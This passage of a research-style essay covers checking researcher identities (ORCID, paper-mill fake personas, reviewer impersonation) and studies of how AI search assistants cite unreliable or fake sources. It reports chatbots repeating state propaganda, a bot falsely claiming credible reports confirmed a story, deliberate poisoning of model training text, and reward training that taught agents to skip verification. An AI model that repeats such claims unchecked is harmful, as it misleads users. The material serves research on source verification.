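According to Shillum and colleagues, 44% of active ORCID records had at least one trust marker in June 2024. Most of these markers are probably publications, because confirmed jobs are rare. SCImago Lab's *Institution-Asserted ORCID Affiliations as Indicators of Research Performance and Institutional Standing* (2026) counts 12.9 million affiliations in ORCID's 2024 public data file. Institutions added only 316,085 (2.5%), and researchers entered nearly all the rest themselves.

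SCImago Lab's headline figure is lower, at 0.89%. The report attributes this to leaving out records with no link to an institution in SCImago's rankings, but its counts contradict that. Institutions had added 307,969 of the 9.2 million linked affiliations, or 3.3%. The 0.89% is an average of each institution's percentage, so a tiny institute counts as much as a huge university.

The average was 1.71% for the top-ranked quarter of institutions and 0.24% for the bottom quarter. An assistant that required a confirmed job would reject nearly everyone, and researchers at lower-ranked institutions most often. Some records also have no publicly visible information. Sandler used a separate category for them when sorting a medical school's faculty in *ORCID Adoption and WashU Medicine*.

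Confirmed email domains could fill part of the gap. About 2.9 million active records had one when ORCID introduced the feature, but most owners would have had to change a setting to make it visible. In March 2026 ORCID's *Registry release notes* announced Researcher Connect, which prompts researchers to link their records to their employer's system. Jisc's *Have you signed up to ORCID Research Connect* (2026) explains that ORCID finds these people by their confirmed email domains, and that the university can add their affiliation once they agree. ORCID has since released a 2026 data file, so someone could now repeat SCImago Lab's count.

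### A valid number for a fictitious professor

The last character of an iD is a check digit, but the calculation differs from the one for an ISSN. A program starts at zero and, for each of the first fifteen digits in turn, adds the digit and doubles the result. ORCID gives 0000-0002-1825-0097 as a sample iD. The seven zeros at the start leave the total at zero. The next eight digits are 2, 1, 8, 2, 5, 0, 0 and 9, and they change the total like this:

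0 → 4 → 10 → 36 → 76 → 162 → 324 → 648 → 1314

Dividing 1314 by 11 leaves a remainder of 5. Subtracting this from 12 gives 7, which matches the last digit. For other iDs, a result of 10 becomes X, 11 becomes 0, and 12 becomes 1.

Josiah Carberry has a valid ORCID iD and a record, but he is a fictitious professor of psychoceramics (the study of cracked pots) and a long-running joke at Brown University. ORCID uses him as an example.

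The range is also worth checking, because ORCID normally draws its numbers from only two. One runs from 0000-0001-5000-0007 to 0000-0003-5000-0001, and the other from 0009-0000-0000-0000 to 0009-0010-0000-0000. An iD that starts with 0000-0007 is therefore probably a typing error or an invention. The two ranges hold about 120 million valid numbers, and at least 8.9 million people had records by 2024. A valid number made up at random within these ranges has at least a one in fourteen chance of belonging to a real person, so the assistant also has to compare the names.

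### Cross-checking a person

An assistant can learn more by comparing records that different people control. Suppose a paper gives its author's ORCID iD and university:

1. Open the ORCID record. Compare the name and field with the paper's, and note who added each entry and when the record was created. A forger needs only a free account to pass this step, although an old account takes planning and trust markers take more work.
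2. Look up the employer in ROR and compare its web domain with any confirmed email domain in the ORCID record. A forger can pass the ROR lookup by naming a real university, but needs an email address there to match the domain.
3. Search Crossref for the iD, and see whether the papers fit together in topic, affiliation and co-authors. Crossref's records can also note whether the author signed in to ORCID or somebody just typed the number. A forger has to publish several papers first, or use the identity of someone who already has.
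4. Find the author's staff page, starting from the university's web address in ROR. A forger needs someone who can edit the university's website, or has to impersonate a person who is already on it.
5. Compare the results, and look for the paper itself on the ORCID record or on a publication list that the author maintains. A forger who invents a person has to keep every record consistent. One who borrows a real person's name gets consistent records for free, but still has to get the paper onto one of them.

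Carberry would pass some of the earlier checks, because Brown University is in ROR and Crossref has test records for papers under his name. The fourth step would expose him, because Brown explains on its website that he was invented as a joke.

ORCID and Crossref may list the same employer for an author only because the author typed it into both ORCID and a journal's submission form. The university's own page, or an affiliation that the university added to ORCID, is independent of the author's claim.

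Many doctoral students and retired professors have no staff page, so a missing page is little reason to doubt an author. A staff page that describes a historian is a much stronger reason for doubt when the paper is about heart surgery.

### Fake reviewers and borrowed names

A patient forger can build a publication record for an invented researcher. In *Paper Mill Use of Fake Personas to Manipulate the Peer Review Process*, Kersjes describes a mill that used 26 invented people in 55 articles published in four Springer Nature mathematics journals between 2013 and 2020. The mill first got two invented co-authors published. Because the journals asked authors to suggest reviewers, the mill could then nominate these two to review papers by other invented authors.

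Half of the 26 published articles, and the journals invited them to review 68 times. The 13 unpublished ones received 25 invitations. Of the 55 articles, 48 cited at least two other articles by the mill's invented authors, so a search for their names would have turned up papers, citations and consistent research fields. Springer Nature confirmed that the authors were fake by asking the institutions they claimed to work for.

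Impersonating a real researcher avoids most of this work. Shah and colleagues report that OpenReview staff found 94 fake reviewer profiles at AI conferences in 2024 and 2025. Dishonest researchers had signed up with other researchers' names, affiliations and publications, then tried to get assigned to review their own papers. They had confirmed an email address for each profile by clicking a link, and 92 of the 94 addresses were at reputable universities. In many cases the university let members and visitors create aliases, so someone with an account could create an address that looked like a colleague's. The other two used the ".edu" domains of defunct institutions.

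Shah estimates that about one in 200 reviewer profiles could be fake, according to Retraction Watch's *University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review* (2025). He bases this on his experience with AI conferences, so the rate may be quite different in other fields. OpenReview blocked the 94 fake profiles before they did real damage. A reader's comment below the article mentions another source of genuine university email addresses, citing Nick Wise, who wrote in 2022 that some universities sell blocks of them to outsiders.

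STM got a different result when it asked 12 publishers how fraudsters sign in. Invented free email addresses ranked first among ten methods, and stolen university addresses ranked eighth. But STM asked for educated guesses, and editors already distrust free addresses, so they may overlook fraud from university accounts. Fraudsters are also likely to switch to university addresses as more journals ask for them.

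The cross-check works least well when someone falsely puts a real researcher's name on a paper. The Scientist's *Impersonation Scandals Shake Academic Publishing* describes how Ariel Karlinsky, a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, learned that an economics conference in Moldova had accepted a paper he hadn't submitted. Dominy, in *Identity Theft in Academia*, reports that predatory journals also use reputable scientists' names to impress future clients. In each case, looking up the name would lead to a real researcher. If the paper is missing from the researcher's own publication list, that is a useful clue, but the list may just be out of date. The surest check is to ask the researcher, using an address from the university's website rather than the one in the paper. An assistant can suggest this to the user when a lot depends on the answer.

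### The STM framework

In March 2025 STM released a draft Researcher Identity Verification Framework for publishers. It builds on the 2024 report's distinction between knowing that a real, identified person controls an account and having evidence that this person is a researcher. STM prefers a confirmed identity, even with no track record, to an impressive track record that nobody can tie to a person, because a confirmed identity means someone can be held accountable.

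Under the framework, publishers set the level of assurance according to risk. Editors and guest editors need the strictest checks because they decide what to publish, while reviewers need somewhat less strict ones. A corresponding author's identity matters more than a co-author's. Risk also varies by journal, since some attract more fraud than others.

In *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing*, Northover compares the methods by whether they establish identity, provide evidence of academic work and create accountability. He coordinated the project for STM. The table combines his list with STM's 2024 report.

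| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Free email address | Control of an inbox | Who the person is |
| University email address | The university gave someone an inbox | The person's role, and whether the name is theirs |
| Signing in through the university | A working account there, and sometimes the person's role | Stolen passwords and corrupt administrators |
| ORCID record with trust markers | Jobs, grants or papers that members have confirmed | Legal identity |
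| Passport or driving licence | Legal identity | Any academic experience |
| Phone or video call | Whatever the editor asks about | Most other claims, since calls take too long for routine use |

None of these methods would catch a real researcher who buys authorship from a paper mill, because the name, passport and job are all genuine. But these methods can make it easier to hold that person responsible afterward.

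Publishers have been slow to adopt the framework. Lloyd (2026) wrote in April, in *Moving From Identifier to Identity for Researchers*, that relatively little had changed and that most editorial platforms still accepted personal email addresses as proof of identity. Lloyd belongs to the STM group behind the framework and runs a company that sells identity services. His interest in wider adoption makes this admission more credible. He says adoption is slow partly because a few companies supply the software that many publishers use.

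One supplier, ChronosHub, presented a design for its submission system in November 2025. *Trust Through Verification* (2025) proposes making the identity check optional at first and calls its effect on research integrity "still a hypothesis". At the same event, Heard of IEEE, a large engineering society and publisher, recommended in *Balancing Trust and Accessibility* that publishers start with reviewers and editors. OpenReview has already adopted several of the measures that Shah and colleagues recommend, including comparing a reviewer's account with the accounts that submitted the reviewer's earlier papers.

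So an assistant can't assume that a journal checked its authors' identities, even for a paper from 2026. A published article also rarely shows which checks its authors passed.

Lloyd expects even small obstacles to help, because mills depend on creating identities cheaply and in bulk. The Springer Nature case suggests the obstacles can't be too small. If each invented person had cost that mill $100 to verify, it would have paid $2,600, or about $47 per article. A mill that charges hundreds of dollars for authorship could afford that. It would struggle more with a check it couldn't pay to pass, such as a university's confirmation that the person works there.

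### Costs to honest researchers

Passport checks raise the most obvious privacy concerns, and ORCID's staff oppose relying on them. Shillum and colleagues call government identification intrusive, hard to apply consistently across countries, and "useful if you want to sue the researcher" but for little else. They would instead use confirmed jobs, grants and papers, which researchers generally make public anyway. STM replies that passports are a last resort and that publishers should collect as little data as possible. ORCID's approach suits established researchers better than newcomers, who may have nothing for a member organisation to confirm. The Springer Nature mill also collected genuine publications for people who didn't exist, which a passport check would have made much harder.

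Other researchers can't use the easier methods. Independent scholars have no university account, and many institutions outside Europe and the United States lack the technology for signing in to other sites. Shah and colleagues found that a surprising number of suitable reviewers had no institutional email address, and that others strongly preferred not to use theirs. A retired reviewer who commented on Retraction Watch's article asked what would happen under such rules to someone who still reviews papers but no longer has a university address.

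Under the framework, someone without a university address could use ORCID trust markers, show an official document or speak to an editor. Shah and colleagues suggest that established researchers could also vouch for newcomers, as they already do on arXiv. These alternatives avoid excluding people without a university address, but the burden is uneven, since a professor only has to click a link while an independent scholar may have to send a passport to a company that checks documents. The alternatives also have to be about as strict as the main route, or fraudsters will use them.

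Checks can also wrongly flag people who share a name. Shah and colleagues want universities to investigate when someone creates an email alias that resembles another person's name, and platforms to remove duplicate profiles. Both measures could affect two honest researchers called Wei Zhang. The framework's reliance on ORCID helps because an iD is supposed to identify a person regardless of name, but many older papers have no iDs. For those papers, an assistant has to match authors by field, co-authors and affiliation, and should say so if two people still fit.

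Identity checks can also reject genuine researchers. If one reviewer profile in 200 is fake, a check that wrongly rejects 1% of genuine reviewers turns away about two honest people for every impostor in the pool, and journals already struggle to find reviewers. STM also warns that authors may move to journals with looser checks, which would penalise the publishers that check most carefully. Both are good reasons to let people who fail one check try another before a journal rejects them.

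## Which sources search assistants rely on

Most everyday questions to an assistant lead to web pages rather than journal articles, and a news site or blog seldom has a DOI or an ORCID iD. Researchers have mostly studied how assistants use such pages by collecting the links assistants cite and then rating the websites. Because the researchers check the sites' reputations themselves, their ratings can't show whether the assistant did.

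### The websites that four assistants cited

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen Chat in the second half of 2025. They chose 100 claims that fact-checkers had already investigated, with 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters such as a Kenyan milk brand. With web search on, they put each claim to each assistant six times, three times as a fact-checker who wanted to verify it and three times as a believer who wanted it confirmed.

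The researchers rated the cited sites using Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades about 8,000 web domains for factual accuracy, and added categories such as government sites and disinformation sites. They also had a language model split each answer into single statements and judge whether the cited pages supported them.

| Assistant | Sources per answer | Sources rated credible | Sources rated non-credible | Answers citing a disinformation site | Statements supported by a cited page |
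|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 84.5% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74.1% |

Non-credible sources were rare, but GPT-5 cited so many sources that 15% of its answers included a disinformation site. Most of these citations probably did little harm, because less than 1.5% of each assistant's statements rested on non-credible sources, and an answer can cite a bad site while rejecting its claim. When Qwen Chat cited a non-credible source, it relied on such sources more heavily than the other assistants did, for about 60% of the factual statements in the answer.

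The user's role made little difference. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 1.8% for the fact-checker and 2.7% for the believer, and GPT-5's was 1.9% and 2.2%. Perplexity's was slightly lower for the believer. The confidence intervals overlap even for GPT-4o, so chance could explain all these differences.

GPT-5 sometimes switched to a slower "thinking" mode, in which 0.4% of its sources were non-credible, compared with 2.2% otherwise. This is promising, but the model used that mode in only 58 of 600 conversations. It also chose when to switch, so those questions may have had better sources to begin with.

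The test was easier than everyday use because fact-checkers had already written about every claim, which they won't have done for a rumour that started yesterday. Depending on the assistant, between 63% and 90% of answers cited at least one fact-checking site.

The ratings can also miss impersonation. Vykopal and colleagues left unrated domains out of their percentages, so a copy of a newspaper's site at a slightly different address would not be counted unless somebody had already listed it as a disinformation site.

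Between 14% and 26% of the statements had no support in the cited pages, depending on the assistant. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a study in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support. The rate of problems is higher when counted by answer, since an answer contains many statements. A European Broadcasting Union study of 3,000 answers to news questions found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds*.

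Local claims had the weakest support from credible sites, which backed about two-thirds of them for three of the assistants and 53% for Qwen Chat. Some of this gap may come from the ratings, since a list of 8,000 domains will miss many small newspapers.

### Fake newspapers and the Pravda network

Some websites imitate news outlets so closely that it makes sense to check whether the outlet exists before checking its reputation. In June 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from a network of fake local newspapers. Sadeghi (2024), who wrote up the audit, attributes the network to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reports that the chatbots repeated the stories in 32% of their answers to 57 prompts and often cited the fake papers as reliable. Checking whether the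 papers existed could have helped, because a real local newspaper normally leaves traces in library catalogues and other local media.

The Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites in many languages, relies on volume. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently to get into models' training text rather than to reach human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites from their own training data. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* counts 207 false claims behind the network's articles.

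In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. A broader audit that August, on false claims in the news, found an average of 35%, up from 18% a year earlier. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, gives rates from 10% for Anthropic's Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise to chatbots declining fewer questions and gaining the ability to search the web, which also made them more useful.

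Perplexity repeated false claims 47% of the time in NewsGuard's audit, although it cited the most credible sites in Vykopal and colleagues' test. Both results can be right because the tests measured different things, and an assistant can cite credible sites and still draw the wrong conclusion. NewsGuard also asked about claims that were circulating at the time, and a search for a new rumour may return no fact-check.

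In one example from June 2025, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight-tracking data confirmed a six-day-old false story that China had flown military aid to Iran, and six said it did. Perplexity's automated account on X also told users that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the story.

### The case for a smaller effect

In April 2025, a month after the Pravda audit, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They asked each chatbot every question eight times, four times from Manchester and four from Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

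They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers in which the chatbot had called the claim disinformation. NewsGuard responds to the second criticism in its account of its methods, explaining that it uses innocent questions, leading questions and requests from a "malign actor" because real users include people looking for confirmation and people who want to produce propaganda. This is a fair reason to test such requests, but a chatbot that writes propaganda on request has not been misled by a source, so those answers reveal little about whether it checks its sources.

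Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda citations to *data voids*, topics on which reliable outlets have written little or nothing, so a search returns whatever else exists. Three of their 13 questions were about claims that major media had widely debunked, and no answers to those questions cited Pravda. All 34 citations were in answers to the ten narrower questions, many of which were about details that appeared only in the network's own stories.

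The pattern is clear but is based on few cases. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, so close to a third of its 104 answers cited the network. Because Alyukov and colleagues repeated each question, the citations may also come from only a few topics.

Data voids and deliberate manipulation can occur together, because someone who wants to plant a claim can choose a subject nobody else has covered, as the inventor of bixonimania did. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that data voids can be artificial, and NewsGuard's Sadeghi, writing in Lawfare, also uses them to explain some of the chatbots' failures. The two sides disagree mainly about how often an ordinary user would encounter such a void. The 5% figure is probably closer to ordinary use than the 33%, although questions built from known false claims still overstate the risk.

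In 30 answers, the chatbots cited Pravda without supporting its claim. They often doubted the claim but rarely told the user anything about the website. They identified the site as a source of disinformation in only one of these answers, and in about a third they treated it as one side of "conflicting reports".

A search assistant can avoid a known unreliable site and still cite its material from elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Copilot can't have stopped completely, because Alyukov and colleagues found it citing Pravda sites in April.

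### Tests from 2026

NewsGuard's rate was still above 28% in January 2026, when it tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In July, NPR and NewsGuard ran a test without any "malign actor" prompts. They took 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran and asked a neutral question and a leading one about each. Six chatbots with web access debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. The other quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures.

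NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, which few other tests have done. A search engine failed if the only relevant results on its first page repeated the false story. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, counting only answers that didn't challenge the story at all. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the search engines, and Microsoft Bing's did worst. A Google spokesperson objected that such questions are rare and that many "failed" answers still contained useful context and links.

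| Date | Tested by | Subject of the questions | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | NewsGuard | Stories from fake local newspapers | 32% |
| March 2025 | NewsGuard | Claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| April 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin-linked claims | 5% |
| August 2025 | NewsGuard | False claims in the news | 35% |
| January 2026 | NewsGuard | False claims in the news | over 28% |
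| July 2026 | NPR and NewsGuard | Recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian stories | about 25% |

The table doesn't show a reliable trend, because the questions, chatbots and definitions of failure changed from test to test.

In NPR's test, AI answers and ordinary search results linked to state-controlled or state-aligned media at largely similar rates, which suggests that much of an assistant's choice of sources comes from the search engine. This comparison gives context for a more alarming figure. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US research institute, found state-aligned sources in 57% of AI answers about global conflicts. That category is much broader than the Pravda network, and an answer about Russia's official position might reasonably cite Russian state media. Such sources can still matter, since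 in NPR's test they appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August on questions it had asked AI models about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects such as AI-generated images and wars. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. A lack of reliable coverage could explain the earlier errors, but the later ones suggest that publishing a correction doesn't always stop models from repeating a false claim.

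A separate Full Fact project found fewer problems on better-documented subjects. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading models 22 questions about matters such as voter ID and asylum support, every day for ten weeks. None of the models repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive topics, though they were inconsistent about naming their sources. Official pages answer many of these questions, so misinformation was not the only material available.

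### What moves a model when sources conflict

Audits of deployed assistants can't separate the model's judgement from the search results it received. Controlled experiments separate the two by giving the model the texts directly. In an early study from 2024, Wan, Wallace and Klein looked at how a text's relevance and style affect whether it convinces a model, but not at the effect of who published it.

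Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of the publisher. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and were equally plausible. The researchers also invented the sources, which included government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users, so the models couldn't have learned anything about them in training.

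They measured how much the labels changed the model's answer:

preference = P(A with labels) − P(A without labels)

P(A) is the probability the model gives the detail in table A. Suppose a model gives the first of two birth dates a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 60% when the first table comes from a civil registry and the second from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues ran every pair in both orders because models also favour certain positions.

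The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. This order is a sensible rough guide, but none of the agencies existed, so the label alone was enough to influence the answer. A forger who invents a "Civil Registry" for a nonexistent town would get the same benefit.

Repetition could overturn the preference. Schuster and colleagues set a government table against a claim from social media and supported that claim in three different ways:

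- When two users each supplied the same table, the models' answers shifted by an average of 34 points.
- When a single table named both users as its source, the shift was only 6 points.
- When one user's table simply appeared twice, the shift was 30 points.

A careful reader would instead give more weight to two people who agree than to one person who says the same thing twice. The models mostly responded to the number of copies. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

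This could help a network like Pravda, which spreads the same claims across many sites. The experiment doesn't show that this happens in practice, because a search assistant may remove duplicate pages before the model reads them. The models also had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, and most were much smaller than the ones in today's assistants.

### False labels on real news stories

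Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but the names of different real outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured the same outlets.

They then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, which collects articles from the left, centre and right. They gave a model three articles about an event and asked it to choose one. The researchers sometimes hid the outlets' names, sometimes showed them, and sometimes swapped them so that, for example, a left-leaning outlet's name appeared on a right-leaning outlet's article.

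Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. They chose right-leaning articles more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. So a false label can change which article a model selects and, in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, which fact it reports.

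A preference for certain publishers can be reasonable, and the models often matched the publisher to the subject. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. The weakness is that they trusted the publisher label without checking it. They couldn't look it up in this experiment, but a deployed assistant with web search can.

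The form of the name also mattered. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it saw the full name, but 53% when it saw the service's real X handle, @apfactcheck. If models recognise an outlet by how closely a name resembles the familiar one, they will trust a genuine account less when its name is odd, and may trust a convincing imitation more. Khan and colleagues warn of this risk but don't measure how often a fake address succeeds.

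Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for such experiments. Khan and colleagues found that models' stated preferences often differed from their choices. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly about credibility, the preference significantly reversed in 38 of 195 comparisons.

### Whether assistants check that a site is genuine

A search assistant can cite a reputable outlet without confirming that the outlet published the story. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, it attributed the claim to a 2025 report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report. The story came from a fake *Le Point* video that pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread.

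*Le Point* would pass existence and reputation checks, because it is a real and well-known magazine. Only an identity check could expose the fake, and the simplest is to search the magazine's own website for the report. In its sixth paragraph, Meta AI did warn that it had found no official confirmation of the number. It had apparently looked for support for the claim without confirming where the claim came from.

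Other answers look more careful. In NPR's test, ChatGPT answered a question about a petition in Taiwan by saying that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. A user would want this from an identity check, but the answer alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT traced the numbers itself or repeated an article that had already traced them.

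None of these studies examined assistants' search logs for existence or identity checks, so they don't show how often deployed assistants make them. Vykopal and colleagues saved the answers and citations, while Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard and NPR judged the answers and, in some cases, the links. Khan and colleagues and Schuster and colleagues supplied all the text themselves, so their models had nothing to look up.

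Logs are better than citations for finding out which pages a search assistant opened. Vykopal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Strauss and others, who found that search assistants often answered without fetching any page, or fetched many pages and cited only a few. An assistant could look up a newspaper's owner, find nothing wrong and leave the lookup out of its answer. It could also cite a famous newspaper without opening its website.

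A log study would need to record what the assistant did after finding an unfamiliar site, such as searching for the outlet's name elsewhere, looking up the domain's registration date, or comparing the address with the real outlet's. The study should include genuine small outlets as well as imitations, so that false alarms are also counted.

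## Training assistants to check and weigh sources

If assistants seldom check their sources, developers could try to train them in three separate skills: using a reliability rating that comes with a document, judging reliability from the source itself, and looking a source up before relying on it. Researchers have trained models to use ratings, and small experiments suggest that models can learn which sources to believe. But no published experiment appears to have trained an assistant specifically to look up whether an author, institution or journal exists. AI companies may have done so without publishing it.

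### Using a rating that comes with a document

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to teach models to use credibility ratings. They took about 15,000 examples of questions with documents and rated each document's credibility as high, medium or low. GPT-3.5 then wrote an explanation of each correct answer that took the ratings into account. The researchers used these examples to fine-tune (further train) three small open models.

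One of their tests used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. In its hardest version, three-quarters of the articles were fakes written by language models, and every fake had a low rating. The table gives the share of questions that each of two of the models answered correctly.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Articles without ratings | 20.4% | 17.9% |
| Low-rated articles removed | 22.3% | 19.2% |
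| Ratings shown | 31.5% | 21.3% |
| Ratings shown, with an instruction to reason about them | 39.4% | – |
| Ratings shown, after ordinary fine-tuning | – | 38.3% |
| Ratings shown, after fine-tuning with ratings | 61.3% | 44.2% |

Fine-tuning Mistral with ratings nearly doubled its score compared with just showing it the ratings. But the Llama results suggest that much of this gain came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the ratings. Fine-tuning Llama on the same data without ratings or explanations raised its score from 21.3% to 38.3%, and including ratings added only 6 points. A second table in the paper lists the model trained without ratings at about 42%, which would reduce the ratings' contribution to about 2 points. Pan and colleagues didn't run this comparison on Mistral.

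The ratings in the training examples measured how relevant a document was to the question, not how reliable its source was. The models still used the reliability ratings in the news test, so they had apparently learned to follow a rating whatever it measured. This helps a developer who wants to pass on the result of a database lookup, but a wrong rating will mislead the model. When the researchers replaced a search program's ratings with correct ones, the trained Llama model's score rose by an average of 14.4 percentage points on three other sets of questions.

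### Learning which sources to believe

A model could also learn from its training text that some sources are usually right. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this with Pythia, a small open model, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained it on questions about famous people, in which a random alias replaced each name, and on statements linking each alias to a person. Every statement began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. Statements from the reliable source always agreed with the answers to the questions, and those from the unreliable source never did.

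The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions. When they asked about the new people, the model answered better if the statement had come from the reliable source. The difference was small, but it was consistent over 20 runs and greater in larger models.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that when the reliable source was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model absorbed the reliable source's false statements more than the unreliable source's true ones. A model could likewise absorb false claims from a hijacked journal, because it uses the name of a journal that has usually been accurate. In one test, the model also absorbed more from a source it had never seen than from the reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this, but if real training had the same effect, a model would tend to believe an invented journal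 it hadn't seen before.

These were toy data. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes tests with longer synthetic documents, some with a clear notice that their contents were false. The notices weakened the models' belief only in the most far-fetched claims, even though the models easily recognised the notices when asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

Some researchers have put each page's web address in front of its text during a model's main training, which reduces the amount of data the model needs. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses learned as much from 60 billion tokens (pieces of words) as a model without them did from 100 billion, while adding a quality score for each page made no noticeable difference. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested scrambled addresses and concluded that addresses help mainly by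 showing which pages share a source. A model can learn to group pages this way without learning which sources are reliable.

Models also have to judge sources they come across while answering a question. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 13 models changed a numerical answer after being told that a particular news site gave a different number. The correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability was only 0.03, where 1 would be perfect. Asking the models to rate the site first raised the correlation to 0.089.

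The models' ratings of the sites help to explain the low figure. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with professional ratings, so they were partly accurate. But how far the models' answers moved had a correlation of only 0.46 with their own ratings, so the models often didn't adjust their answers to match. Training could improve the ratings or the models' use of them. Ashkinaze and colleagues released about 280,000 questions that could be used for this, but left the training to others.

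*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) trains models to judge a source's reliability before using its answer, though the sources are other AI agents rather than websites. The model first sees only an agent's past answers and writes a profile of its reliability. It then sees the new question and the agent's answer, so it can't base the profile on whether the new answer sounds right. A developer could try the same approach with a journal's record of retractions. *CrEst* (2025) instead estimates a document's credibility from how well it agrees with the other documents, which would favour any forger who publishes the same claim many times.

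### Learning to look a source up

An agent with a search tool won't necessarily use it to check anything. *DRNOISE* (2026) reports that research agents often skip the underlying records when a page gives a direct answer, a tendency it calls "verification inertia". In one of the paper's tests, misleading documents cut a GPT-5.4 agent's accuracy by 48 percentage points.

Developers often train search agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists rewards for correct answers, repeated attempts, extra searches and good evidence.

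Rewarding only the final answer can teach an agent to check less. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), an agent trained this way learned to answer from the last few clues in a question without verifying the others, and it cited fewer pages than before. Adding a reward for cited evidence made it cite more, but an agent can cite a page without finding out who published it.

Other training comes closer to checking sources, but a fake journal could still pass:

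- *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) subtracts a full point if any reference in a model's output is missing from the log of papers that its searches returned. This discourages invented references, but a fake paper in the index counts as real.
- *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model on 350 passages to find the paper that each one cites. Every passage has a real answer, so the model gets no practice in concluding that a paper doesn't exist.
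- The agent in *Harness-1* (2026) has to verify a claim before it can give a document the top rank. It does so against documents it has already found, which is a support check.

*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) estimates how reliable a model's conclusion is at each step and uses that estimate to score the model's choice to search or carry on, from −1 to 1. The reward combines the average of these scores with points for a correct answer. The model in the paper searches for evidence it lacks, but a developer could use the same kind of reward to encourage lookups of unfamiliar journals and discourage unnecessary lookups of well-known ones such as *Nature*.

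*SCI-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training a model to judge whether papers exist. Its model, Sci-PRM, scores the steps of another model's scientific work, including its searches for papers. When tested on whether papers were real, Sci-PRM rejected 88% of fabricated ones, up from 74% for its base model, but accepted only 54% of real ones, up from 43%.

The training helped on both counts, but Sci-PRM still rejected nearly half of the real papers. If 2% of papers were fabricated, only about one in 27 of the papers it rejected would be fabricated. Sci-PRM also doesn't look anything up when it judges, because its developers wanted to avoid waiting for slow tools. They used its scores as a reward to train another model, which then did better on chemistry and biology questions, but those results don't show whether that model became more careful about its sources.

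### Prompts, filters and compulsory lookups

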